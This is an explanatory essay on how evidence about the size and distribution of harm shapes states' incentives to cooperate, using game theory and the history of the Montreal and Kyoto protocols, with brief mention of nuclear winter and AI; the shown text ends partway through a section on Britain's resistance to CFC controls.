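# How evidence about who is harmed changes states' incentives to cooperate: ozone, nuclear winter, climate change and AI

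## The claim, and the ideas needed to test it

No authority can force a state to join or keep to a treaty against a shared danger, such as a thinning ozone layer or a warming climate. Scientific evidence can influence what governments want by showing how much damage a danger will do in total or which countries it will hurt. According to one explanation of why some agreements succeed, evidence about who will be hurt has more influence, because a government that learns its own country will suffer has a reason to cooperate that a large but distant loss does not give it. That reason should be strongest when the harm reaches every state, including those that cause it, and no state can pay to avoid it. If this is right, anyone who wants states to cooperate on newer dangers, such as those from advanced artificial intelligence, should study who would be hurt as closely as how badly.

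The claim starts from the United States' different responses to two environmental treaties. In 1987 it led the negotiation of the Montreal Protocol, which cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously. In 1997 governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it. President Bush (2001), in *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig*, said he opposed it because it "exempts 80 percent of the world" and would seriously harm the American economy.

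Yet the two problems look very similar. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) points out that many nations create both risks, that rich countries caused most of the damage in each case, and that future generations stand to lose the most. Both kinds of gas also stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and in both cases the United States was probably the most important actor. By the figures Sunstein cites, it accounted for almost half of the world's use of ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the mid-1970s and between a fifth and a quarter of greenhouse gas emissions in the mid-2000s.

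Party politics does not explain the difference. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, ratified the Montreal Protocol. Under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, the Senate voted 95 to 0, before the Kyoto talks opened, against any climate treaty that would hurt the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. National character does not explain it either, because Europe also switched sides. Britain, for example, resisted controls on CFCs but later pressed for controls on greenhouse gases. The White House did not deny the basic mechanism of climate change. Three months after his letter, Bush (2001), in *Press Release on Global Climate Change*, explained that greenhouse gases trap heat and that their concentration had risen substantially since the industrial revolution. The letter did call the science of causes and solutions incomplete, so doubt played some part, but its first objections were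 about who would pay.

Sunstein explains the US response to the two treaties by what Americans expected to gain and lose at home. Official estimates suggested that the United States would gain from the Montreal Protocol's ozone controls even if it acted alone, while prominent estimates suggested that it would lose from the Kyoto Protocol even if everyone complied. This fits the claim but doesn't establish it, because complying with Kyoto was also estimated to cost more than ten times as much as complying with Montreal. A government that considered only this cost might have made the same two choices. Sunstein also warns that two treaties provide only two data points.

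### The three dangers

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. CFCs from spray cans, refrigerators and foams rise into that layer and release chlorine, which destroys ozone, according to the UN Environment Programme's *20 Questions and Answers*. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Industrial countries were the main cause. During the Montreal talks, India and China complained that nations with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90 percent of CFCs. Every state has since ratified the Montreal Protocol, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The ozone layer should recover later this century, according to NOAA (2026), the American agency that helps monitor it. NOAA also reports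 that unusual weather made the 2026 hole over Antarctica the seventh largest in 48 years.

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow a nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block enough sunlight to disrupt farming around the world for several years. The states that fire the weapons would cause the cooling, but virtually every country would feel it. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review that the US Congress requested, describes this worldwide effect as a key implication of the first studies in the 1980s. The severity of the cooling is much less certain. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* reports that scientists are divided, and the National Academies review lists unknowns at every step, from how much of a modern city would burn to how high the soot would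 rise.

Climate change is the warming that follows when carbon dioxide and other gases trap heat near the earth's surface. Most of the carbon dioxide comes from burning coal, oil and gas. Everybody contributes because the production of all goods and services emits greenhouse gases, as the economist Barrett observes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. The United States was the largest emitter when it rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and China has since overtaken it.

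### Size, share and own harm

Imagine a danger that would cost the world's states 100 billion dollars in total. That total is the size of the harm, *L*. A state that would bear a tenth of it has a share, *λ*, of 0.1 and stands to lose 10 billion. Suppose it can avoid 4 billion of that by adaptation, which means reducing its own losses without reducing the cause, for instance by building sea walls. Its own harm is then 6 billion. A state's share is zero if the danger does not affect it and negative if it benefits overall, as a cold country might if its harvests improve in a warmer world.

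The two kinds of evidence correspond to *L* and *λ*. The claim must have exceptions, because a state's own harm depends on both. For example, a state that already knows it will bear a tenth of the damage has more to fear when scientists double their estimate of the total. An increase in the total does not harm a state whose share is zero.

### What it means to change what a state wants

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this more precise. Suppose a state can either cut its pollution or carry on, and the others face the same choice. The state's ranking of outcomes is the order in which it prefers the four possible results. It might, for example, like it best if everybody cuts and least if it cuts alone. A choice is dominant if it is best for the state whatever the others do. If a country's smoke mostly makes its own citizens ill,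 and filters cost less than the illness, fitting filters is its dominant choice.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. For example, two countries on a shared sea may each save money by dumping untreated waste, whatever the other does, even though both would rather pay to keep the sea clean than have it polluted. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but not otherwise. For example, if a weed in the river between two countries grows back unless both clear it, clearing it is worthwhile for each country only if the other does the same.

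Here is how one state might rank the four outcomes in these games and in two other situations:

| Situation | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only the others cut | All cut | Nobody cuts | It cuts alone |
| Assurance game | All cut | Only the others cut | Nobody cuts | It cuts alone |
| Cutting always pays | All cut | Only the others cut | It cuts alone | Nobody cuts |
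| Cutting never pays, and a joint cut is worse than none | Only the others cut | Nobody cuts | All cut | It cuts alone |

Evidence changes what a state wants, in this sense, when it moves the state from one of these rankings to another. Sunstein argues that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma over either the Montreal Protocol or the Kyoto Protocol, because cutting CFCs was in its interest whatever other states did, and Kyoto looked worse for it than no agreement. He adds that climate change itself may well be a prisoner's dilemma that a better treaty could solve.

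Barrett, by contrast, argues that protecting the ozone layer has the main features of a prisoner's dilemma. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because states rank the outcomes differently. The United States would have gained by acting alone. Developing countries saw too little benefit at home to justify cuts, and they joined in return for side payments (money or technology).

But Barrett's account also contains a rival explanation of Montreal's success, which is the treaty's threat to restrict trade with states that stay outside it. Under such a threat, every state prefers to join once enough others have. Joining then resembles an assurance game, even if paying to protect the ozone layer is still a prisoner's dilemma. Any test of the claim therefore has to allow for the fact that a treaty's rules can change how a state ranks the outcomes without new evidence about who is harmed.

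A game with two players and two choices each is a drastic simplification. Barrett calls it a gross error to treat a world of some 190 countries as a two-player game. Real states also choose how much to cut, and then there may be no dominant choice. If each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last, a state has less reason to cut when others have already cut more.

### Free-riding, and two meanings of "non-excludable"

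Free-riding means benefiting from protection that others provide without contributing to it, as a fishing fleet does when it keeps catching the tuna that its neighbours have agreed to spare. Barrett distinguishes this from staying out of a treaty. States can all sign and still free-ride if each promises too little, and a state that stays out because it has no interest in the protection is a bystander rather than a free-rider. The distinction matters for the claim because evidence that a bystander will be harmed could persuade it to join, whereas a free-rider may already know that it is at risk and be counting on others to deal with it.

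Making the danger look bigger may not help with free-riders either. Barrett reports the "depressing" result that cooperation is often harder to achieve when it would bring the largest gains. In those cases only severe penalties will deter free-riding, but the threat to use them is not fully credible because they also hurt the states that impose them.

The word "non-excludable" can refer to the harm or to the protection, which makes this difficulty easy to miss. A state has a reason to act against harm that nobody can escape, but it has a reason to let others act if nobody can be denied the protection. Ozone depletion involves both, because no country can put up its own ozone layer, and a country that bans CFCs also protects countries that keep making them.

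The term "non-excludable harm" properly covers only harm that no state can escape by spending on its own protection. Whether a state can free-ride on other states' restraint is a separate question. A rich state can avoid part of the damage from warming with sea walls and air conditioning, and it also benefits when other states burn less coal, whether or not it cuts its own use. Both facts weaken its incentive to cooperate. An attacker in a nuclear war would be in nearly the opposite position. It could not keep out the soot from the cities it had burned, and other states' restraint would not spare it, because the soot would come from its own attack.

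### Unequal shares and perceived harm

Harm can be universal, meaning it reaches every state, and still be very unequal. Ozone loss occurs worldwide, but according to UNEP, the average loss is smallest in the tropics and largest at high latitudes. The resulting skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, and Sunstein suggests that this may be one reason some developing countries saw little to gain from the Montreal Protocol. A government that knows only that a danger is global therefore doesn't know how much its own country would be harmed, which is what it most wants to know.

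Governments respond to the harm they perceive, which can differ from the true harm. Sunstein does not endorse any of the figures he cites and asks only what officials believed at the time. He notes that most senators do not base their decisions on technical cost-benefit analysis, but that a rough perception of the magnitudes affected how some of them behaved. How easily people can picture a harm matters too. After the first warnings about CFCs, American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, which Sunstein attributes partly to the vividness of skin cancer and partly to how little they lost by giving up spray cans. Britain had a good deal to lose from ozone depletion, as a northern country with a mostly light-skinned population, but its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers, and for years opposed strict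 controls.

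## How a state's own harm enters its ranking of outcomes

A government that expects its own country to suffer still has to ask whether preventing the damage is worth the money. Suppose that a state can cut its pollution at a cost *c*, and that the cut would prevent harm of *L* to all states together. (Here *L* counts only the harm that this one state's pollution causes.) The state pays all of *c* but keeps only its share of the benefit, *λL*. If it cares only about itself, it will cut without any agreement when

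*λL* > *c*

The world as a whole gains whenever *L* is greater than *c*, which is a much easier condition to meet. A cut that costs 6 billion dollars and prevents 10 billion of damage gives the world a net gain of 4 billion, but a state that bears a tenth of the harm would pay 6 billion to save itself 1 billion. Cuts like this, where *c* lies between *λL* and *L*, are the ones that need an agreement.

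Governments choose how much to cut as well as whether to cut. Economists therefore usually model a country's payoff as the benefit from its own emissions minus the damage it suffers from everyone's, as *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) explains. In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) derive the resulting rule for carbon dioxide. A region acting for itself cuts emissions until cutting the next tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne does at home. A planner acting for the whole world would count the damage in every region and cut further. If a tonne did 100 dollars of damage worldwide, including 15 dollars at home, the region would stop when cutting another tonne cost more than 15 dollars, and the planner would stop when it cost more than 100. The region is comparing *λL* with *c* one tonne at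 a time.

### Four cases with two states

Two states now face the same choice. Each causes harm that it could prevent at a cost of 6. The table shows how much each state gains or loses compared with the case where neither cuts, with the first state's figure first.

| Case | *L* | Shares (%) | Both cut | Only the first cuts | Only the second cuts | Result without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
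| (a) | 10 | 50/50 | 4, 4 | −1, 5 | 5, −1 | Nobody cuts |
| (b) | 10 | 70/30 | 8, 0 | 1, 3 | 7, −3 | Only the first cuts |
| (c) | 10 | 120/−20 | 18, −10 | 6, −2 | 12, −8 | Only the first cuts |
| (d) | 20 | 50/50 | 14, 14 | 4, 10 | 10, 4 | Both cut |

In case (a), each cut is worth 5 to each state. A state that cuts alone pays 6 and gains 5, so it loses 1 while the other gains 5. If both cut, each pays 6 and gains 10, but each still does better by not cutting, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Birdal's *Political Economy of Environmental Protection* uses the same payoffs, taken from the economist Todd Sandler, to show how states acting rationally can fail to provide something they all want.

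The total harm is the same in case (b), but the first state now saves 7 by spending 6, so it makes its cut regardless of what the second state does. The second state saves only 3 from each cut by either state, so it never makes one. It would gain nothing from a treaty under which both cut, because it would spend 6 to save 6.

In case (c) the second state benefits from the pollution. Each cut by either state loses it 2 in benefits, so it never cuts and would prefer that the first state didn't either. The first state cuts anyway. If the second state cut too, the first would save another 12 and the second would lose 8. A side payment of 10 would therefore leave both better off, but the second state would be cutting only because it was paid.

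Case (d) goes back to equal shares and doubles the harm. Each state saves 10 by spending 6, and both cut unprompted.

Case (a) counts against the claim that universal harm makes states cooperate, because the harm reaches both states, including whichever one causes it, and neither cuts. More states make this worse. If *n* states share the harm equally, each gets only 1/*n* of the benefit of its own cut, so it will act alone only if *L* is greater than *n* times *c*. With a cost of 6, *L* has to exceed 12 for two states and 1,140 for 190 states. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the philosopher David Hume's eighteenth-century description of the problem. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project will fail if he backs out, but that among a thousand people, each looks for an excuse to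 leave the work to the rest.

Unequal harm can lead to a better outcome, as case (b) shows, but only if the harm falls on a state that pollutes heavily. Imagine a small island that bears 90 percent of the damage from a pollutant but emits hardly any of it. If its own emissions cause a total harm of 2, eliminating them would spare it only 90 percent of that, or 1.8. To avoid more of the damage, it would have to persuade or pay other states to cut their emissions.

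A country's incentive to cut emissions also depends on where the pollution lands. Gases that destroy ozone mix through the atmosphere, so it makes little difference which country releases them. Sulphur from power stations travels with the wind. Birdal describes models that account for this by giving each country a separate share of the harm from each other country's emissions. A country deciding whether to cut alone considers how much of the harm from its own emissions falls on itself. It may suffer badly from acid rain and still gain little by fitting filters, if the rain comes from its neighbours' smoke and its own smoke blows abroad.

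### How far own harm has to move

In the two-state example, a state's ranking of outcomes depends only on how much one cut is worth to it. If a cut is worth more than 6, the state gains by cutting whatever the other state does. Between 3 and 6, the state is in a prisoner's dilemma and would welcome a treaty that bound both states to cut. Between 0 and 3, it would turn down the same treaty, because its own cut would cost 6 and the two cuts together would be worth less than 6 to it. Below 0, it most prefers that neither state cuts.

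New evidence changes the ranking only if it moves the state across one of these thresholds. Suppose a state bears half the harm and scientists raise their estimate of *L* from 7 to 11. Each cut is then worth 5.5 to this state instead of 3.5. Its gain from a treaty requiring both states to cut rises from 1 to 5, so it has more reason to negotiate, but it still prefers to let the other state do the cutting. A rise in *L* from 10 to 14 would lead it to cut, because each cut would then be worth 7. Evidence that its share of the harm was 70 percent rather than 50, with *L* still at 10, would have the same effect on this state.

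The two changes affect the other state very differently. Shares must add up to 100 percent, so if one state's share of the harm rises to 70 percent, the other's falls to 30 percent and only the first state cuts. If *L* rises to 14 and the shares stay equal, both states cut. In this example, evidence about the size of the harm leads more states to cut, so the arithmetic alone gives no general advantage to evidence about who suffers.

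Evidence about shares can turn a state that expects to gain from the pollution into one that expects to lose, which evidence about size cannot do. A larger *L* only makes the state in case (c) more opposed to cuts, since it now has more to gain from the pollution. The model supports this part of the claim best. The effect is hard to isolate in practice because the two kinds of evidence often arrive together. For example, a study that finds damage in a country nobody had thought at risk raises both that country's share and the world's total.

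### Olson's privileged group

The economist Mancur Olson arrived at the same condition in the 1960s, when he asked why groups with a common interest so often fail to act on it. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from the common benefit to provide it alone. That member's fraction of the gain has to be larger than the cost divided by the whole group's gain. In the notation used here, *λ* > *c*/*L*, which is equivalent to *λL* > *c*.

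A privileged group acts, but usually does too little. In case (b) the two states would gain a total of 8 if both cut, but they gain only 4 because one does not. The state with the most at stake also bears the whole cost of cutting. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The weaker state can exploit the stronger one because the stronger one cannot credibly threaten to stop cutting. If the first state in case (b) withheld its cut in protest, it would forgo a gain of 1.

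Birdal describes the United States as the privileged actor in the protection of the ozone layer. He also models a "fully privileged" game, in which each contribution costs its provider 3 and brings 6 to every state, so all of them contribute, as in case (d). He recognizes that this game cannot explain why a treaty was needed, because states in that position would contribute without one. He therefore argues that some countries, especially poorer ones, value the protection less. In his example, such a country gains 2 from a contribution that costs it 3, so it stays out unless enough other states join to impose a trade penalty of 2 on outsiders. Joining then leaves it 1 better off than staying out.

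A penalty *p* for staying out adds to the left side of the inequality, which becomes *λL* + *p* > *c*. A side payment for joining does the same.

### Adaptation as a cap

So far, no state could protect itself. If a state can, its own harm is never more than the cost of protection, because a sensible government would pay 5 to avoid a loss of 20. The next table returns to case (d), where each state's pollution does 10 of damage to every state, including itself. It shows a state's total loss from damage, cuts and protection when complete protection is unavailable, when it costs 12 and when it costs 5.

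| Price of complete protection | Both cut | Only the other cuts | It cuts alone | Nobody cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | 6 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 12 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 |

If protection costs 5, it is cheaper than a cut, so neither state will cut and neither wants a treaty. A larger damage estimate would not change this, because each state would still lose only 5 if *L* doubled again. This is the best reason for the condition that nobody can buy a way out. A state's own harm rises with *L* in proportion to its share, but if the state can buy protection, its loss stops rising once it reaches the price of that protection.

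If protection costs 12, the states are in an assurance game, where each does better to cut only if the other does. A state that cuts alone pays 6 and still suffers 10 from the other's pollution, a total of 16, so it does better to keep polluting and buy protection for 12. But if the other state cuts, cutting too costs 6 and avoids 10 in harm. Without protection, each state would cut whatever the other did.

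Economists have found that adaptation can strengthen states' incentive to cut emissions as well as weaken it, as is commonly feared. Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016) show in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game* that adaptation can lead to larger agreements and deeper cuts if it makes the states' cuts complements, meaning that a cut by one gives the others more reason to cut. In the example, one state's cut gives the others more reason to cut when protection costs 12, but not when it costs 5.

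A state's income also matters. *To mitigate or to adapt* models regions that can protect themselves equally well by cutting emissions or by adapting. It concludes that high-income regions do both and low-income regions only cut emissions, assuming that adaptation gets cheaper as the world cuts more. Rich states may therefore be able to pay to avoid part of a danger that poor states cannot escape, and cuts by rich states would often prevent the most harm.

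### When one cut changes the value of another

Before adaptation was included, a cut was worth the same to a state whether or not the other state also cut, so each state in the four cases had a dominant choice. For many real dangers, though, the value of a state's cut depends on whether the other state also cuts.

Suppose two states share the damage from pollution equally, and each additional unit of pollution does more damage than the last. The first cut prevents harm of 20, and a second prevents only 10 more. Each cut costs the state that makes it 6. If one state cuts alone, it gains 4 and the other gains 10. If both cut, each gains 9. Each state would therefore cut if it were sure that the other wouldn't, but would prefer that the other cut alone. Game theorists call this chicken, after two drivers who race towards each other until one swerves. Both states may hold out in the hope that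 the other will cut, even though either would gain by cutting alone.

DeCanio and Fremstad (2013) point out in *Game theory and climate diplomacy* that very cautious states might both cut emissions in a game of chicken. Such a state chooses the action whose worst outcome is best, and here the worst outcome is a gain of 4 if it cuts and nothing if it doesn't. The result is fragile because a bolder state can exploit the other's caution and keep polluting.

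Other dangers can be prevented only if everybody helps. Birdal mentions a round island on which each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall, so everybody floods if any stretch is too low. In his version of the game, building costs each side 4 and brings each a benefit of 5, but only if both build. This is an assurance game, in which each side's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to build. Building is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will build is more than 80 percent. If the flood would do twice as much damage, so that the benefit is 10, a chance of just over 40 percent is enough. The larger danger makes cooperation much easier without changing how each side ranks the outcomes, so a test that looked only for changes in ranking would miss this effect.

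DeCanio and Fremstad list every game of this kind that could describe climate negotiations between two states. Each state can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 combinations, of which 144 are distinct games. Because they use rankings instead of sums of money, they don't have to compare a dollar of damage in a rich country with a dollar of damage in a poor one. They keep only the 25 games in which both states prefer joint cuts to joint pollution and each state's pollution harms the other.

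In eight of the 25 games, both sides like joint cuts best, and joint cutting is the only outcome that neither side could improve on by changing its own choice. DeCanio and Fremstad call these games, which include case (d), "no-conflict" and suggest that the Montreal Protocol may have been one. Three of the other games are the prisoner's dilemma, which is case (a), and two close relatives. Five are chicken and its variants. One is the assurance game, in which both sides also like joint cuts best but can get stuck with no cuts. In six "unhappy" games, one state cuts while the other pollutes. Case (b) matches one of these, except that its second state values joint cuts and no cuts equally. In the last two games, one side wants to change its choice whatever the outcome.

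DeCanio and Fremstad leave out case (c) because they consider the evidence that some regions would gain from warming too thin, and so assume that no state would. That assumption may be right about the climate, but it removes the only case in which evidence about how harm is divided among states can have an effect that evidence about the total harm cannot.

They also argue that evidence of severe danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma over the climate into an assurance game. Increasing *L* cannot do this in the simple two-state example, because a large enough increase moves a state directly from never cutting to always cutting. Their argument depends on the premise that a single large polluter could eventually cause a catastrophe alone. Free-riding on the other side's cuts would then be unattractive, because a state's own pollution would be enough to cause the disaster.

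### Do states behave this way?

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, try to predict governments' positions from roughly these quantities. They sort countries by how vulnerable they are to the damage and how much it would cost them to cut emissions. They expect vulnerable countries with low costs to push for strict rules and countries with the opposite combination to resist them. "Bystanders", with low vulnerability and low costs, and "intermediates", with high vulnerability and high costs, should fall somewhere in between.

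Their predictions largely held for the ozone negotiations. For acid rain, the predictions fit the pushers well, but most countries in the other three groups did little. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also report a separate test by the political scientist Ian Rowlands, which covered climate policy in 24 countries and three possible responses. Eleven countries behaved as predicted, which is weak support because random guesses would have got about eight right.

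Some critics have suggested that the cost of cutting emissions could explain government policy well enough without vulnerability. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that cost alone would not easily explain why any country accepts costly measures. But they also found that countries accepted stricter ozone rules as this cost fell, and that some favoured strict rules because they hoped to sell the new technology. A fall in *c* can make *λL* exceed *c*, just as a rise in the state's own harm can. To attribute a policy change to new evidence about harm, one therefore has to check how the cost of cutting emissions changed over the same years.

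## Ozone depletion: a harm that reached the largest emitter

Between 1971 and 1987, Americans learned that CFCs from their spray cans and refrigerators could give them skin cancer. By 1986, chemical companies were also making progress on replacements. The United States therefore expected more harm from CFCs and a lower cost of preventing it, and either change could have made its government want a treaty.

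### From a theory to American deaths

In 1971 scientists linked ozone loss to skin cancer. Sunstein cites an early estimate that losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina described how CFCs could cause such a loss. Each chlorine atom that CFCs release survives its reaction with ozone and can destroy more, in a catalytic chain. CFCs can last between 40 and 150 years, according to Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010). Together, these findings gave Americans, the largest users of CFCs, reason to think they were endangering themselves.

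The National Academy of Sciences then estimated the danger to Americans. It expected each 1 percent loss of ozone to raise non-fatal skin cancers by about 4 percent, according to a 1981 article in the magazine *Regulation*. A loss of 16.5 percent would mean several hundred thousand more cases in the United States alone.

In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that could reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The agency banned most CFC spray cans the next year, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 percent. Congress acted without evidence that ozone had fallen or that anyone had been harmed, as Grundmann points out in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012). A predicted harm at home and a cheap way to reduce it were enough for this first step.

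The evidence that had led the United States to ban CFC aerosols was not enough to bring about further restrictions. The Reagan administration was reluctant, and in 1982 members of the American delegation to the ozone talks said that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. New findings revived the issue. In 1985 researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957, and in 1986 a group from NASA and WMO concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses. These findings mainly concerned the size of the harm rather than who would suffer it, since hardly anyone lives in Antarctica and Americans had known since the 1970s that a thinner ozone layer would affect them.

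By the spring of 1987, Reagan's cabinet was divided over CFCs. The State Department and EPA wanted a treaty that would freeze CFCs and then cut them by half, in steps of 20 and 30 percent. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials who questioned the science and opposed the second step. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, documents the dispute.

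In May the President's Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs and benefits, and one of its members reported the figures in a memo, *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987). Using EPA's risk assessment, Moore estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer, among people then alive and those born up to 2075. He valued this benefit at $1,328 billion after discounting, or about $1.3 million per death, and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. The further 30 percent cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. Moore thought it also appeared justified, though by a much smaller margin.

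The Council counted only American lives. It left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all damage other than to health, so the true benefit could have been larger. It could also have overstated the benefit by assuming that people would not change their behaviour, for example by wearing hats and sunscreen. But even if such precautions had prevented nine in ten of the deaths, the remaining benefit would still have been about ten times the cost.

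The Council of Economic Advisers had at first been sceptical. In *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the Council's talking points for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June, its economists complained that environmentalists had too often cried wolf, and explained that they had come to support a strong treaty only after examining the best data available. This is the most direct evidence in the ozone case that an estimate of harm to a country changed a position inside its government. Reagan wrote in his diary on the day of the meeting that he did not yet "have the answers". By 24 June he had approved every option that the State Department and EPA both supported.

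### The case for acting alone

The Council's estimate was for a treaty that other countries would also join. Whether the United States faced a prisoner's dilemma depends on what it would have gained by cutting alone. EPA estimated this as well. Sunstein takes its figures, in billions of 1985 dollars, from Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*:

| | With the treaty | The United States acts alone |
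|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

On these figures, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would have gained $1,352 billion by cutting alone. Its own share of the benefit, *λL*, was about 65 times the cost, *c*.

This does not quite prove that cutting CFCs was the United States' dominant choice. That would also require comparing cutting with free-riding on other countries' cuts, and the table does not include a case in which only the United States kept using CFCs. But free-riding would have been better for the United States only if American cuts contributed less than $21 billion of the $3,575 billion in benefits, or about 0.6 percent. Such a small share is hard to believe, because the United States had recently been the world's largest user of CFCs.

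The benefits are much less certain than the table suggests. They rest on a projection of more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and most of the victims had not yet been born. DeCanio (2003), an economist who had worked on the Council's staff, recalls in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that officials adopted a principle of neutrality between generations. He argues that any reasonable comparison then favoured controls overwhelmingly. As Sunstein notes, the future generations that the officials were helping were also Americans.

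Sunstein also gives a rough worldwide estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, that puts the treaty's benefits at about $1.1 trillion up to 2060. That is less than a third of what EPA expected for the United States alone. The two estimates cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly, but the gap shows how much depends on how far ahead the analyst counts. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, accuses EPA of grossly overstating the danger in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*. But the conclusion about acting alone would still hold unless EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of more than 65.

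American officials did not talk as though they wanted to act alone, which is a more awkward problem for Sunstein's explanation. In their notes for the June meeting, the Council's economists warned that unilateral controls "would only disadvantage" American consumers and make industry less competitive, while other producers "would get a free ride". The complaint about free riding is consistent with EPA's table, because a state that gains by cutting alone still prefers that others cut too. On EPA's figures, their cuts were worth another 2,202 billion dollars to the United States. But the claim that unilateral controls would "only disadvantage" consumers is hard to reconcile with EPA's estimate that such controls were worth 1,352 billion dollars to the country. Sunstein's explanation requires officials to have believed that the United States would gain by cutting alone, and some of the most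 important ones seem to have believed otherwise.

American officials had another reason to want a treaty, which the table does not show. The State Department expected that if the talks failed, the courts would force EPA to impose cuts on American industry anyway. Officials who expected this had to choose between cutting alone and cutting with other countries, so even those who saw no value in unilateral controls would prefer a treaty that also bound foreign competitors.

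### What states did before the treaty bound them

If several countries stood to gain by acting alone, they should have reduced CFCs without being forced to. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this on the emission cuts that countries made in the late 1980s, using estimates from the World Resources Institute. Their model assumes that each state provides ozone protection for its own benefit and takes other states' contributions as given, which economists call Nash behaviour. If states acted this way, those with larger national incomes should have made larger cuts, after allowing for differences in how much each valued ozone protection.

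Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern, and the relationship was close to a straight line. *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), an earlier version of the paper, reports that income and two measures of taste explained most of the variation in cuts. Murdoch and Sandler suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". Many countries had cut their emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required.

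The data may not support this conclusion. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the World Resources Institute's figures were estimates used to fill gaps. The estimates overstated the cuts that countries had reported to UNEP, and the method used to produce them seems to have created a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP data, he rejected the straight-line relationship.

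Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time had only the institute's information to respond to. They added that UNEP's figures could also mislead, because large producers probably stockpiled CFCs before switching to substitutes. The first point helps explain what governments believed about other countries, but it does not show that the cuts took place, which the original result requires.

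Other economists have reached different conclusions about whether the treaty mattered. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions they would expect with and without cooperation, and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied countries' decisions to ratify the treaty rather than their emissions, and rejected free-riding as an explanation for those decisions.

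Some producers increased their output while the talks went on. World output of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5 percent a year between 1974 and 1982, but then grew by about 6 percent a year until 1987. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) investigates why by estimating how producers in the United States and in the rest of the world, mostly Europe and Japan, responded to each other's output. Before 1975, foreign producers made 1.06 extra tonnes for every extra American tonne. Between 1983 and 1987, with a treaty in prospect, they made 1.78. The American response to each extra foreign tonne fell from 0.84 to 0.58 tonnes between the same two periods.

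Auffhammer and colleagues suspect that foreign producers made more CFCs to raise the baseline for future cuts, since treaties often set reductions relative to past output. They estimate that this added about 200,000 tonnes, roughly 1 percent of all the CFCs the world had ever produced. These numbers are rough, because they rest on only thirty years of data and reduce the whole world to two players. Still, they make it hard to argue that the treaty only formalized what countries were already doing. Murdoch and Sandler studied cuts made at the end of the decade, when governments either had a treaty or expected one, and nobody can observe what those governments would have done without it.

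### Britain and the European Community

Britain was under the same thinning ozone layer as the United States, yet its government resisted controls. This is puzzling if only a country's own harm counts. On EPA's figures, the United States gained about 65 times the cost of each tonne of CFCs that it cut alone. Britain had about a quarter of the American population, so if each person faced the same risk, a rough estimate is that Britain should have gained about 16 times the cost. Britain gets less sun and may have faced higher costs, but a 16-fold return is large enough to allow for both.

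One reason for the resistance was that a ban on CFC sprays would have cost Britain much more than the United States. The United States had already banned most of them, so the ban it proposed for other countries in 1983 would have protected it at almost no further cost. CFC exports were an important source of foreign currency for Britain. Industry in the European Community also warned that strict rules would destroy tens of thousands of jobs.

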